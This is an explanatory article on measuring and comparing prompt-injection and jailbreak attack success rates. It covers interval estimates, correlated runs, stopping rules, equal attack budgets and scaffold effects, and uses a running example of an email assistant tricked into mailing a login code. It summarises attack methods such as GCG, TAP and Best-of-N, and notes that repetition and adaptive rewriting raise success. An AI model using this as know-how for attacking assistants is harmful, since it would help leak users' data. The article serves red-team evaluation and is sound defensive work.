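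These were attacks on chat models, and the beta distribution assumes that every request will eventually succeed if repeated enough times. That may be reasonable for text, but an assistant whose mail tool blocks unknown addresses might never send the code by email, even after a million attempts. A red team should therefore be careful about extrapolating far beyond the number of attempts it has made.

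### How precise is 8 out of 20?

A confidence interval gives the range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with the data. The Wilson interval works well for small numbers of runs, and Bhardwaj uses it in *AgentAssay*. With an observed rate p̂ from m runs, its two ends are

(p̂ + z²/2m ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/m + z²/4m²)) / (1 + z²/m)

where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For an observed rate of 40%, this gives:

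| Leaks and runs | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 12% to 77% |
| 8 of 20 | 22% to 61% |
| 40 of 100 | 31% to 50% |
| 160 of 400 | 35% to 45% |

Halving the width of the interval takes roughly four times as many runs. The at-least-once and every-time rates both increase with the single-attempt rate, so the team can calculate their ranges directly from the ends of the single-attempt interval. For three attempts, the at-least-once rate could plausibly be anywhere from 52% to 94%, and the every-time rate from 1% to 23%.

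A simpler textbook interval, p̂ ± 1.96√(p̂(1 − p̂)/m), is misleading when no attack succeeds. After 50 harmless runs, its lower and upper limits are both 0%, which wrongly implies that the team has proved the assistant safe. An attack with a 6% success rate would still produce 50 harmless runs in a row about 5% of the time, so the team can only rule out rates above about 6%. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit after m harmless runs is 3/m, so lowering it to 1% takes about 300 runs, and lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000.

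A team can use the same arithmetic to work out how many runs it needs to see an attack work. A 95% chance of at least one success takes ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) runs, rounded up, where p is the attack's success rate. An attack with a 5% success rate needs 59 runs, and one with a 40% rate needs only 6. The developer who closed the ticket after one harmless run could have made a fair test in an afternoon. Planning for the lower end of the red team's interval, 22%, would have been safer and required 13 runs. If all 13 had been harmless, the developer would have had good reason to look for a difference between the two set-ups.

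### Why 200 runs can be worth only 19

Suppose the red team now builds ten different inboxes, runs the attack 20 times in each and finds 80 leaks. Treating the 200 runs as independent gives an interval of 33% to 47%. That interval is too narrow for estimating the average rate across inboxes of this kind, because runs in the same inbox share whatever makes that inbox easy or hard to attack.

Much of the current advice on this problem comes from Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024). Miller treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger, imagined set. Repeating a question therefore gives more information about that question but none about the ones left out. For this reason, Miller warns against pooling repeated answers as if they were independent, and recommends first averaging the answers to each question, then calculating the standard error (the typical size of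 the chance error) from those averages.

Different questions can also be related. In the reading test DROP, several questions refer to the same passage, and accounting for this raised one model's standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points. The Python library *evalci* (2026) does these calculations.

The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how much the scenario matters:

ρ = variance between scenarios / (variance between scenarios + variance within scenarios)

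It is 0 if all scenarios have the same success rate, and 1 if every run in a scenario ends the same way. With T runs in each scenario, the number of independent runs that would give an equally precise average is

effective runs = total runs / (1 + (T − 1)ρ)

For ten inboxes with 20 runs each and a correlation of 0.5, the effective number of runs is 200/10.5, or about 19. The interval widens to roughly 21% to 62%, about as wide as the one from the original 20 runs, although it now describes an average over inboxes instead of a single inbox. It is still slightly too narrow, because the team has to estimate the spread between inboxes from only ten of them. A t-distribution accounts for this and gives about 15% to 65%. More runs in the same ten inboxes would barely help, since the effective number cannot exceed 10/0.5, or 20.

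A correlation of 0.5 is realistic for agents. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) reports correlations from 0.30 to 0.77 for agents run up to 64 times on each question in GAIA and FRAMES, two benchmarks that require reasoning and web research. The lowest correlation was for GPT-4o with web search on the hardest GAIA questions, where it was right 6.6% of the time. The highest was for GPT-5 with web search on the easiest GAIA questions.

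Those tests involved no attacker, but CAISI's averages suggest that attack success rates may vary at least as much between scenarios. If success rates follow a beta distribution, a rise from 57% to 80% over 25 attempts corresponds to a correlation of about 0.7. This estimate is rough because it comes from only five tasks.

Mustahsan and colleagues consider a high correlation between runs of the same question desirable because it means the agent behaves consistently. But it also means that reruns add little information to an estimate of the average. One formula in their paper doesn't account for this, because it divides by the total number of runs. For GPT-4o with web search on 50 FRAMES questions, it would give a margin of about ±1.7 points. Their results table lists an interval of 52% to 75%, which is about seven times as wide and much closer to the truth.

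Lowering the temperature can make the problem worse. Miller gives the example of a true/false test in which the model's chances of being right are spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. Setting the temperature to 0 triples the variance between questions. If a temperature of 0 made each inbox leak either every time or never, the 200 runs would give no more information than 10.

### Thousands of messages, a few tricks

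Attack messages can form clusters too. In *PIPETTE*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran two automated attack programs, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against the small model Qwen3-4B on 560 pairs of user task and injection task. PISmith produced 7,132 successful attack texts and succeeded at least once on 69% of the pairs. RL-Hammer produced 4,282 and succeeded at least once on 33%.

The researchers then trained the model to resist each collection and tested it with three kinds of attack it had not seen. The most effective attack succeeded on 19 of 40 test pairs after reinforcement learning on PISmith's larger collection, and on 11 after the same training on RL-Hammer's smaller collection. Training on the larger collection gave the weaker defence in three of four comparisons.

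He et al. suspected that RL-Hammer and PISmith both kept rewording a few tricks. To test this, they had a language model describe how each attack text worked, and condensed the descriptions into a dictionary of strategies. Another model then rated how well the dictionary explained a separate set of attacks. If the programs had kept finding new strategies, the score should have risen as the collections of attacks grew. On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, and PISmith's stalled or fell after the first two of nine stages.

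The evidence for this explanation is suggestive but limited. There were only forty test pairs, and Zorz (2026) points out in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that the researchers chose them because simple attacks had already worked there. The dictionary score also depends on a model's ratings and on a single family of unseen attacks.

Still, the number of messages can overstate how much evidence a red team has. Suppose the team tries 7,132 messages on the email assistant, once each, and all are rewordings of ten tricks. If the outcomes of messages that use the same trick have a correlation of 0.5, the 7,132 messages give about as much information as 20 independent attacks. The team should group its messages by trick before calculating an interval, just as it groups its runs by inbox.

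### Dividing a budget between scenarios and runs

With n scenarios and T runs in each, the variance of the average success rate is

variance between scenarios / n + variance within scenarios / (nT)

If the total number of runs, nT, is fixed, the second term doesn't change. Mustahsan and colleagues conclude that evaluators should use as many scenarios as they can and repeat each one less often. The table applies their formula to 200 runs, with an average rate of 40% and a correlation of 0.5.

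| Design | Standard error of the average | Effective runs |
|---|---|---|
| 200 scenarios, 1 run each | 3.5 points | 200 |
| 50 scenarios, 4 runs each | 5.5 points | 80 |
| 20 scenarios, 10 runs each | 8.1 points | 36 |
| 10 scenarios, 20 runs each | 11.2 points | 19 |

In Mustahsan and colleagues' example, 100 questions with 4 runs each give a standard error 68% lower than 10 questions with 40 runs each. They assume the variance between questions is five times the variance within them, which implies a higher correlation than any they measured. At a correlation of 0.5 the reduction is still 65%, so their advice doesn't depend on that assumption.

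*SEA* (He, Han et al., 2026) seems to use the first design in the table. Its benchmark tests whether an attacker can persuade an agent to send money or private data. Running its 320 tasks once each on 13 agent configurations under two types of attack would take 8,320 runs, and the paper reports over 8,000. On the 160 Chinese tasks, ordinary social engineering succeeded in 16.9% of cases against GPT-6 and 18.1% against GPT-5.4, a difference of two tasks.

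Running each task once is an efficient way to estimate the average success rate, but it doesn't show whether the failed attacks would work on a second attempt. The 160 tasks also aren't fully independent, because they consist of 40 scenarios at four difficulty levels each.

New scenarios also take work to design, about an hour per task in that benchmark, whereas rerunning an old one takes almost no human effort. If building a scenario takes the same resources as s runs, the most efficient number of runs per scenario is √(s(1 − ρ)/ρ). For example, if the correlation ρ is 0.5 and building a scenario takes the same resources as 16 runs, each scenario should be run 4 times.

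Miller's example also supports using a small number of answers per question. When success probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, going from one answer per question to four halves the variance, but no number of answers can reduce the single-answer variance by more than two thirds.

A team often wants both an average success rate and a close look at the worst cases. With 200 runs, it could try 40 inboxes three times each, then run the four that leaked most often another 20 times each. Only the new runs should count towards those four inboxes' rates, because the team chose them for first results that were partly luck. If all 40 inboxes had a true rate of 40%, two or three would be expected to leak in all three first runs. To check one finding, such as the original email attack, the team should use all the runs on that inbox.

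### How many runs to plan

Somebody who wants to detect a change needs to decide how small a change matters. Bjarnason and colleagues calculated how many runs each of two agents needs for an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level. With σ as the standard deviation between runs and Δ as the difference, the number is about

2 × (2.8 × σ/Δ)²

At the median standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points, detecting a 5-point difference between two agents takes 2 runs per agent. A 2-point difference takes 9 runs per agent and a 1-point difference takes 36, because halving the difference quadruples the number of runs needed.

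A "run" in that table is a complete pass through 500 coding problems, so 9 runs means 4,500 executions of each agent. A red team with fewer scenarios can't use the same numbers. With a 40% average rate and a correlation of 0.5, the result of one pass through ten inboxes would vary by about 11 points by chance. Detecting a 10-point difference would take 19 passes, or 190 executions per agent, and detecting a 2-point difference would take about 470 passes.

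Bjarnason and colleagues' formula also applies only to the scenarios in the test. To draw conclusions about new scenarios, a team needs Miller's formula, which includes the variance between questions. In one of Miller's examples, two models answer the same 198 questions. Raising the number of answers per question from 1 to 10 reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points, but even an unlimited number would leave it at about 6.6, and reducing it further would require more questions.

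### Stopping early

A team that pays for every run will want to stop as soon as the answer seems clear, but doing so can badly distort the estimated success rate. Suppose the team stops at the first leak and reports one leak in however many runs it made. If the true rate is 40%, the reported rate will average 61%, because the first run leaks in 40% of such tests and the team then reports 100%. If the true rate is 5%, the reported rate will average 16%.

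With several scenarios, the estimate can be too low or too high. Suppose half of the inboxes leak 80% of the time and the other half 10%, so the true average is 45%, and the team stops testing each inbox after its first leak. *Cortex* (2026) distinguishes two ways of summarising unequal numbers of attempts. Pooling all the attempts would give about 18%, because most of them would be on the resistant inboxes. Averaging the inboxes' individual rates would give about 57%.

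A team that fixes the maximum number of attempts in advance can stop at the first leak without affecting the at-least-once rate, because further attempts can't change the result. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) defines the rate in a way that allows this. A team that wants the single-attempt rate can instead plan to stop at the r-th leak, with r at least 2, and use the unbiased estimate (r − 1)/(N − 1), where N is the number of runs made. If the red team had planned to stop at the eighth leak and it came in run 20, the estimate would be 7/19, or 37%.

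Checking a confidence interval repeatedly causes a similar problem. Bhardwaj gives the example of an agent that must pass at least 85% of the time and has an observed pass rate of 90%. The verdict is "inconclusive" after 50 runs and after 100, and becomes "pass" after 200. An evaluator who checks at all three points and stops at the first definite verdict is more likely to reach a wrong one by chance than an evaluator who checks only once.

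*Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends confidence sequences for this situation. These are series of intervals that, with 95% probability, all contain the true rate, so the evaluator can stop at any time. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026), which is about research into the inner workings of models, gives a simple version that also works for attack rates. After n runs, the margin on either side of the observed rate is

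√(ln(2/δₙ) / 2n), where δₙ = 6 × 0.05 / (π²n²)

After 200 runs in one inbox, the margin is about 19 points, compared with 7 for the Wilson interval. More refined versions are narrower, but being able to stop at any time always reduces precision.

A team that only needs to choose between two rates can stop much sooner. *AgentAssay* includes the sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald invented. Suppose the developer wants to know whether the leak rate is nearer 10% or 40%, and accepts a 5% risk of wrongly concluding 40% and a 10% risk of wrongly concluding 10%. The test keeps a running score that starts at zero:

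- each leak adds ln(0.4/0.1) = 1.39
- each harmless run adds ln(0.6/0.9) = −0.41
- the developer stops and concludes 40% if the score reaches ln(0.90/0.05) = 2.89
- the developer stops and concludes 10% if it falls to ln(0.10/0.95) = −2.25.

Six harmless runs in a row are enough to conclude that the attack success rate is 10% rather than 40%, and three leaks in the first six runs are enough to conclude that it is 40%. The test takes about 10 runs on average if either rate is correct, whereas a fixed-size test with the same error risks takes 18.

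Pass rates that are closer together take more runs to tell apart. For rates of 90% and 80%, with the same error risks, Bhardwaj's formulas give an average of about 54 runs, whichever rate is the true one. A test of fixed size would need about 100. The paper's worked example gives averages of 52 and 34 runs, but these don't follow from its formulas.

The sequential test gives a decision, but the leak rate observed when it stops is a biased estimate. If the first three runs all leak, the developer can reasonably reject a leak rate of 10%, but shouldn't report one of 100%.

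Bayesian methods start from a prior, a distribution of how plausible each rate is before the test, and update it after every run. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) points out that the updated distribution depends on the results and not on the rule for stopping. If the developer starts by considering all rates equally plausible and stops after a leak in the first run, the estimate is 67%, with a 95% range from 16% to 99%. That is far more sensible than the observed rate of 100%, but with only one run it depends heavily on the prior.

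*Knowing When to Stop* also requires the evaluator to present the scenarios in random order. It warns that the results may be invalid if the model changes during the test or if earlier results determine which scenarios come next. A red team that rewrites its message after every failure is using earlier results in this way, so each run tests a different attack. *Cortex* counts such a series of revisions as one trial with a fixed budget, so 20 rewrites that end in a leak count as one success in one trial, not one success in 20 trials.

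## When two attack success rates can be compared

Suppose a company is choosing between two email assistants. The first is the one the red team attacked, which leaked the login code in 8 of 20 runs (40%). The second assistant's vendor tried 200 published injection messages on it, once each, and reports that 30 succeeded (15%). These rates don't show that the second assistant is safer, because its vendor used messages written for other models, while the red team wrote its message for the assistant it was attacking. The second assistant could be just as secure as the first, or less secure.

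### Comparable quantities and valid measurements

Chouldechova and colleagues set out two conditions that together justify comparing two rates. The first, which they call conceptual coherence, is that the target quantities (the true values that the rates estimate) must be worth comparing. The second is that each rate must be a valid measurement of its own target quantity. They illustrate the first with a medical trial that compares three-year survival under the standard treatment with two-year survival under a new one. Enrolling more patients would make both figures more precise, but the comparison would still unfairly favour the new treatment.

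What an attack success rate measures depends on the attacker's goals, what counts as success, what the attacker knows and may do, and how several tries at the same goal combine into one result. Two teams can differ on any of these and still call their result an attack success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers often define the rate ambiguously and leave the calculation out of their published code, so readers may be unable to tell whether two rates measure the same thing.

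A measurement can be invalid even if the target quantities match. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 supposedly harmful requests that an earlier study had used to compare jailbreaks. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. They judged that one of the ten requests about political activities clearly broke OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline and two were harmless. A model that answers harmless requests like these gets a higher attack success rate without being any less safe. A judge's error rates can also differ between attacks, or between systems. Attacks that add nonsense text to a request may cause more false alarms, because they can produce garbled replies that a judge mistakes for harmful ones.

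### The best of 392 replies against a single reply

Chouldechova and colleagues' main example is a published comparison of two jailbreak methods on Llama 2 13B Chat. The newer method, Generation Exploitation, had a success rate of 0.89, and the older one, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), had 0.31. The published conclusion was that the newer method was more effective.

GCG adds a suffix to a harmful request and improves the suffix over 500 steps. The researchers then generated one reply to the request with its final suffix and judged that reply. Generation Exploitation leaves the request unchanged and varies the model's sampling settings. The researchers generated eight replies under each of 49 settings, or 392 replies per request. A scoring model picked the most harmful-looking reply, and only that one went to the judge.

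The 0.89 is therefore roughly the share of requests for which at least one of 392 replies was harmful. If each reply to a request has a 1% chance of being harmful, independently of the others, the chance of at least one harmful reply is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or 98%. The number of replies alone could explain the gap between 0.89 and 0.31. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer test would have scored GCG on the best of 392 of its 500 intermediate suffixes.

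They also tested whether the sampling settings themselves made the model more vulnerable. They generated 49 replies to each of 100 requests under each setting. The success rate for a single reply stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the share of requests with at least one harmful reply in 49 rose with temperature. Higher temperatures made many requests less likely to succeed, but gave some chance of success to others that had almost none at lower temperatures.

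Two agents can have the same attack success rate after one attempt and very different rates after ten. Suppose one email assistant leaks on every attempt in two out of ten inboxes and never in the other eight, while another leaks 20% of the time in all ten. Both have a single-attempt rate of 20%. After ten attempts in each inbox, the first has leaked in 20% of inboxes, and the second has probably leaked in about 89%.

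Repeating an unmodified request can also match elaborate attacks. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the 160 requests to Llama 2 7B Chat without any jailbreak and generated 50 replies to each at a temperature of 2. At least one reply was judged harmful for 83% of the requests. The earlier study had reported 88% for the best of its 17 jailbreaks on this model, with about 50 tries each, and less than 60% for most of the others. The two studies used different judges, and some of the requests were harmless, so the 83% isn't a good measure of danger. Even so, a new attack tested over 50 tries should have to beat 50 tries of the unmodified request.

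### Equal budgets

*Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gives 11 jailbreak methods the same budget of calls to the target model. An attack on a request counts as successful if any reply within the budget is harmful. The paper budgets target calls because every attack without access to a model's internals has to make them and anyone can count them. Providers also limit these calls, and an attacker who makes too many may lose their account.

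Which attack succeeded more often depended on the number of calls allowed. On 200 harmful requests to Llama 3.1 8B, TAP, which uses a second language model to rewrite its prompts, succeeded on 60.5% within 5 calls. Best-of-N, which only makes random changes to the prompt, succeeded on 43.5%. Within 100 calls, Best-of-N led by 96.0% to 91.5%. The target model also mattered, since on GPT-4o TAP was still far ahead after 100 calls, by 85.0% to 54.5%. A claim that one of these attacks is stronger therefore has to specify the call budget and the target model.

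Counting target calls leaves out some of the work an attack requires. ReNeLLM used the fewest target calls, 3.9 per request, and succeeded on 98.7% of requests on average. But it can call its own attacking model many times to rewrite a prompt before it sends anything to the target. He and colleagues count those calls separately, which seems right, because the extra calls use computing power but don't expose the attacker to detection.

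For the email assistant, the natural unit is one delivered message that the assistant has one chance to read. A run may involve a dozen calls to the model, but the attacker doesn't control or pay for them. The budget should also specify what the attacker learns after each try. TAP uses the target's replies to improve its next prompt. Someone who emails a stranger's assistant sees only whether the code arrives, so an attack that depends on reading replies may do much worse against a real inbox than in a test.

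### Repeating an attack and revising it

Two teams allowed the same number of attempts can use them differently. One may send the same message ten times, while the other rewrites its message after every failure. Suppose both start with a message that works 5% of the time. Ten repetitions give about a 40% chance of at least one leak. If each revision adds 5 percentage points, so that the tenth message works half the time, the chance is about 97%. Only the 40% figure describes a single attack. The 97% figure describes a team's ability to find a better one, and the at-least-once formula for repeated runs doesn't apply to it.

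In CAISI's tests of an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the attack success rate rose from 11% to 81% because the red teamers wrote new attacks rather than repeating old ones. They developed the new attacks on a random subset of the user tasks in AgentDojo's office workspace and measured the 81% on tasks they had held back, so the increase wasn't due to fitting the attacks to the tasks used to measure it. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's other three environments.

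The agent was equally secure at 11% and 81%, because only the attacks had changed. The older attacks showed that this Sonnet model was much more robust than its predecessor against known methods, but not how it would do against an attacker who had studied it.

An adaptive attack is harder to repeat than a fixed one. A fixed set of messages gives every agent the same test, but developers may train their models to resist those messages, which makes the test too easy. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* argues that security evaluations have to keep adapting, as real attackers do. Adaptive attacks differ in wording from one agent to the next, so a fair comparison has to keep the attackers' procedure the same. For example, the same team could spend two days and 500 runs on each agent, then measure how often its best message for that agent succeeds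 in fresh runs.

### Attempt counts in system cards

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5, a published report on the model's abilities and risks, gave prompt injection success rates after 1, 10 and 100 attempts. These rates count an attack as successful if at least one attempt works, so the 100-attempt rate can't be lower than the single-attempt rate for the same test.

Later results for Anthropic's models vary greatly depending on the test. The figures for Opus 4.6 and 4.8 come from VentureBeat's reporting on their system cards, and those for Opus 4.7 come from Anthropic's engineering blog.

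| Model | Test | Attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Coding environment, no safeguards | 200 | 0% |
| Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
| Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no safeguards | 200 | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.7 | Gray Swan's Agent Red Teaming benchmark | 1 | about 0.1% |
| Opus 4.7 | Gray Swan's Agent Red Teaming benchmark | 100, adaptive | 5–6% |
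| Opus 4.8 | Browser, no safeguards | 1 | 31.5% |
| Opus 4.8 | Browser, with safeguards | 1 | 0.5% |

The single-attempt rates for Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 come from different tests, so they don't show that Opus 4.7 was more than 100 times as secure as Opus 4.6 or that Opus 4.8 then lost all of that progress. Rows from the same test are easier to compare. In the graphical interface, safeguards lowered the 200-attempt rate for Opus 4.6 by about 21 points. VentureBeat also gives browser results for three models tested under the same conditions, with rates of 31.5% for Opus 4.8, 50.7% for Sonnet 4.6 and 5.9% for Mythos Preview.

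Even from the two figures for Opus 4.7, we can't tell how much the attacker gained by adapting. If every attempt had an independent 0.1% chance of success, repetition without adapting would succeed about 10% of the time within 100 attempts, more than the 5–6% Anthropic measured. Rounding may explain part of this gap, because a true rate of 0.06% would give about 6%. Every attempt at some goals may also have failed.

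OpenAI has reported prompt injection results as a robustness score. According to VentureBeat, the GPT-5.5 card gives a score of 0.963 against known attacks on connectors, which link the model to outside services. GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 0.998. If the score is the share of attacks that failed, the attack success rate rose from 0.2% for GPT-5.4 Thinking to 3.7% for GPT-5.5. That is an eighteenfold increase, though the change looks small in the robustness scores. These rates still can't be compared with Anthropic's, because Anthropic's browser test used an attacker that adapts, while OpenAI's test used known attacks.

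OpenAI later added prompt injection results to its GPT-5.6 card. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that direct attacks rarely succeeded, while attacks through tools and outside content succeeded more often. OpenAI also reports that GPT-6 Astra handles harmful requests in agentic settings, such as requests to help with fraud, more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol. This isn't evidence about prompt injection, because those requests come from the user, and a model could become better at refusing them without becoming better at ignoring instructions in a stranger's email.

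An outside benchmark that tests several developers' models the same way avoids many of these problems. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 had the lowest attack success rate yet seen on one of Gray Swan's prompt injection benchmarks. That result supports ranking the models under the benchmark's own attacks and number of attempts, but the ranking may not hold under different ones.

### The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena

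Dziemian and colleagues ran the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, a competition that is one of the largest attempts to compare models under attack. Attack success rates on its 13 models ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. All the models faced the same pool of attackers and the same rules, but participants chose which models to attack and how often.

To spread the effort evenly, the organisers replaced the models' names with false ones that differed for each participant, and listed the models in the order of those false names. Most models had 130 to 160 attackers each. Still, Gemini 2.5 Pro received 19,600 attempts and Opus 4.5 only 12,000, and a few skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the results. Participants could also adapt an attack that worked on one model for use on another.

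The models didn't all face the same scenarios either. Three couldn't process images, so they skipped the computer-use scenarios and were tested on 29 scenarios instead of 37. The type of scenario had a large effect on success rates. Attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded 16.2% of the time in computer-use scenarios and 8.9% in those with ordinary tools. Dziemian and colleagues calculate that Gemini would still rank as the most vulnerable model without the computer-use scenarios, but by a much smaller margin. Most models also ran with extended reasoning off, but Gemini 2.5 Pro, Kimi K2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 ran with it on.

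Dziemian and colleagues found no clear link between a model's attack success rate and the number of people who attacked it, and they conclude that the differences in rates reflect the models. This is convincing for the models with the highest and lowest rates, since uneven effort is unlikely to produce a seventeenfold gap. It is less convincing for models with similar rates, because the number of attackers doesn't measure their skill, and one person who finds a working template can add dozens of successes. Dziemian and colleagues also warn against treating the absolute rates as measures of security in real use.

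The share of scenarios with at least one success gives different results for the same competition. Participants broke Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scenarios and Opus 4.5 in 13 (35%). OpenAI later used this measure to test GPT-Red, an automated attacker, on its own copy of the Arena. GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for people. This is strong evidence that GPT-5.1 was more vulnerable than the competition had suggested, but weaker evidence about the relative skill of people and GPT-Red, because the organisers added GPT-5.1 only in the second of the two main waves, which gave participants less time to attack it.

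After the competition, Dziemian and colleagues sampled up to nine successful attacks for each combination of model and scenario, then reran the resulting 2,679 attacks on all 13 models and two others. This gave every model nearly the same attacks, and the ranking changed. Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 45%, was now less vulnerable than Qwen3 VL 235B at 53% and Nova 1 Premier at 51%. Opus 4.5 was still the most robust, at 2.5%.

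How well an attack transferred depended heavily on which model it had originally beaten. The 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on every other model. None of those that had beaten Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5, although they succeeded 25% to 64% of the time on more vulnerable models. Most of the 2,679 attacks came from the less robust models, so the test was easier for a robust model than a test built from attacks on similarly robust models would have been. If a vendor reports a low success rate for attacks written for another model, a company choosing an assistant should therefore ask how hard that model was to attack.

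### Why winning attacks do worse on a retest

Many of the 2,679 winning attacks failed when rerun against the same model. This would happen even if the models and the test stayed the same, because the winners include attacks that succeeded by luck as well as reliable ones.

Suppose a red team tries 1,000 different messages on the email assistant, once each. The team doesn't know that 200 of the messages work half the time and the other 800 work 5% of the time.

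| | Reliable messages | Unreliable messages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages tried | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |
| Expected successes in the first run | 100 | 40 | 140 |
| Of those, expected successes in a second run | 50 | 2 | 52 |

The 140 winners had a 100% success rate in the first run because the team selected them for succeeding. In the second run, about 37% of them succeeded (52/140). If the team kept only those 52 and ran them again, about 48% would succeed, since almost all the lucky messages would have dropped out. In general, if p is each message's true success rate, the winners' expected success rate on a retest is the average of p² divided by the average of p.

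This effect can look like an improvement. If a developer retests an unchanged assistant on the 140 winning messages, the success rate falls from 100% to 37%. The same thing happens when somebody selects attacks for beating model A and then tries them on model B. The right comparison for model B's rate is a fresh run of those attacks on model A, not the original 100%.

In the Arena, the retest rates for the Claude and GPT models were 50% or more. That is surprisingly high for Opus 4.5, when only 0.5% of all attempts on it succeeded. If every attempt had had the same 0.5% chance, only about one rerun in 200 would have succeeded. A great many of the attempts must almost never work, while a few work at least half the time. The 0.5% therefore mostly measures how hard it was to find a good attack. An attacker who obtains a message that worked has a far better chance than 0.5%.

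Selection also affects the transfer results, because Dziemian and colleagues tested each model on a set that included the attacks selected for having succeeded against it. Opus 4.5's attack success rate of 2.5% amounts to about 67 successes. Between 22 and 44 of these were reruns of the 44 attacks selected this way. Without those 44 attacks, its rate would be between about 0.9% and 1.7%.

Dziemian and colleagues recommend running each attack several times in future competitions. A red team can avoid most of the problem by separating discovery from measurement. If the email attack's 20 runs included the run that led the team to choose this message, the team should exclude it and report 7 leaks in 19 (37%). If all 20 runs came later, the 40% needs no correction.

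### The scaffold is part of the result

*AI Agent Harnesses Can Change Red Teaming Results* (Underhill, 2026) reports that the security company Lasso tested how much an automated attacker depends on its scaffold, the program around the attacking model. Lasso kept the model, prompt, tools and targets the same and changed only the scaffold, using either Anthropic's Claude Agent SDK or the open-source framework deepagents. Five models each attempted 20 missions five times in each scaffold, for a total of 1,000 runs.

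The two scaffolds had almost the same average success rate, but individual models' rates differed widely between them. Kimi K2.6 succeeded in about 1% of runs in the Claude Agent SDK and about 24% in deepagents. TechTalks' *Why the agent harness matters as much as the model in AI security* (2026) explains that the Claude Agent SDK uses Anthropic's message format, so Lasso had to translate the messages for other companies' models. With the translation, Kimi's attacks lasted an average of 1.0 turn, compared with 14.3 in deepagents. The 1% rate therefore reflects a broken connection and badly understates Kimi's skill.

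The scaffold also affected which attacks a content filter blocked. Both scaffolds sent their requests through the same filter on Microsoft's Azure. On four missions, it blocked about 20 of GPT-5.4's attacks from deepagents but none from the Claude Agent SDK. The requests differed in format, which was apparently enough to change the result.

Lasso also counted 43 combinations of model and mission, out of 100, in which attacks succeeded under only one scaffold. Many of these differences could be due to chance, because each combination had only five runs per scaffold. If an attack succeeds 13% of the time under both scaffolds, there is about a 50% chance that one will show at least one success and the other none. If it succeeds 25% of the time under both, the chance is still 36%. Kimi's 1 success against 22, however, could not be due to chance.

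Lasso has a commercial interest in these results. Its marketing says it tests customers' applications with attacking agents that it builds, and a finding that testing the model alone isn't enough helps sell that service. Some of the published numbers are also hard to reconcile. TechTalks reports that the attackers claimed 303 successes, of which 155 were false, and missed 30 real ones. That makes 178 real successes, or 18% of 1,000 runs, but a Lasso engineer gives the true rate as 25%. The figures would agree if Lasso had counted only about 700 runs.

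Studies of ordinary coding tasks have found much smaller scaffold effects. Arjmandi (2026), in *Harness or Model?*, ran 80 tasks with Claude Opus 4.8 in the same two scaffolds that Lasso used. The model solved 48.8% in Anthropic's scaffold and 50.0% in deepagents. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) found that the choice of scaffold changed the solve rate by at most 8 percentage points, although token use varied fortyfold. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) ran three models in three scaffolds on 642 tasks and found that the scaffold explained only 0.3% of the variance in outcomes, compared with 2.7% for the model and 32% for the task.

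These averages can hide opposite effects, as Lasso's did. In Arjmandi's test, Anthropic's scaffold was 9.0 points behind on 61 repository tasks and 23.7 points ahead on 19 contest tasks. Arjmandi divided the tasks this way after seeing the results and recommends a new test to confirm the pattern.

Scaffolds may matter more when the agent is the target of an attack. *Your agent detected the attack and ran it anyway* (Churchill, 2026) describes HarnessRisk, a benchmark of 128 attacks hidden in the material that agents work with. The attack success rate ranged from 12.6% to 80.9% depending on the scaffold, while the agents completed between 75% and 97.6% of their ordinary tasks. In *SkillSafetyBench*, changing the scaffold moved the attack success rate by 17 points for one model and by less than 1 point for another. One possible reason scaffolds would matter more under attack is that developers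 tune all of them to complete tasks, so they end up about equally good at that. They still differ in whether the agent needs permission before it acts and in how they present outside text to the model.

An attack success rate therefore describes a model in a particular scaffold. If an automated attacker wrote the messages, the description should also include that attacker's model and scaffold. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* and Lasso's engineer both recommend reporting results for the model and scaffold together, and the engineer also recommends changing one part at a time.

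### What has to match

The company choosing between two email assistants can now check their rates against each other. Suppose it obtains these details from the red team and the second vendor:

| What has to match | First assistant (40%) | Second assistant (15%) |
|---|---|---|
| Goals and scenarios | One login code in one inbox | Ten goals in 20 inboxes |
| Event that counts as success | The code arrives in the attacker's mailbox | The assistant tries to carry out the attacker's goal |
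| Attacker's knowledge | The team studied this assistant | Strangers wrote the messages for other models |
| Attempts and unit | One message, 20 runs | 200 messages, one run each |
| Selection of attacks | The team chose its best message, then made new runs | The vendor used every message on a public list |
| Model, settings and scaffold | The product as customers use it | The same model in a test scaffold |
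| Safeguards | Mail filter on | Mail filter off |
| Judge and excluded runs | Mailbox check, no exclusions | Language model judge, failed runs dropped |

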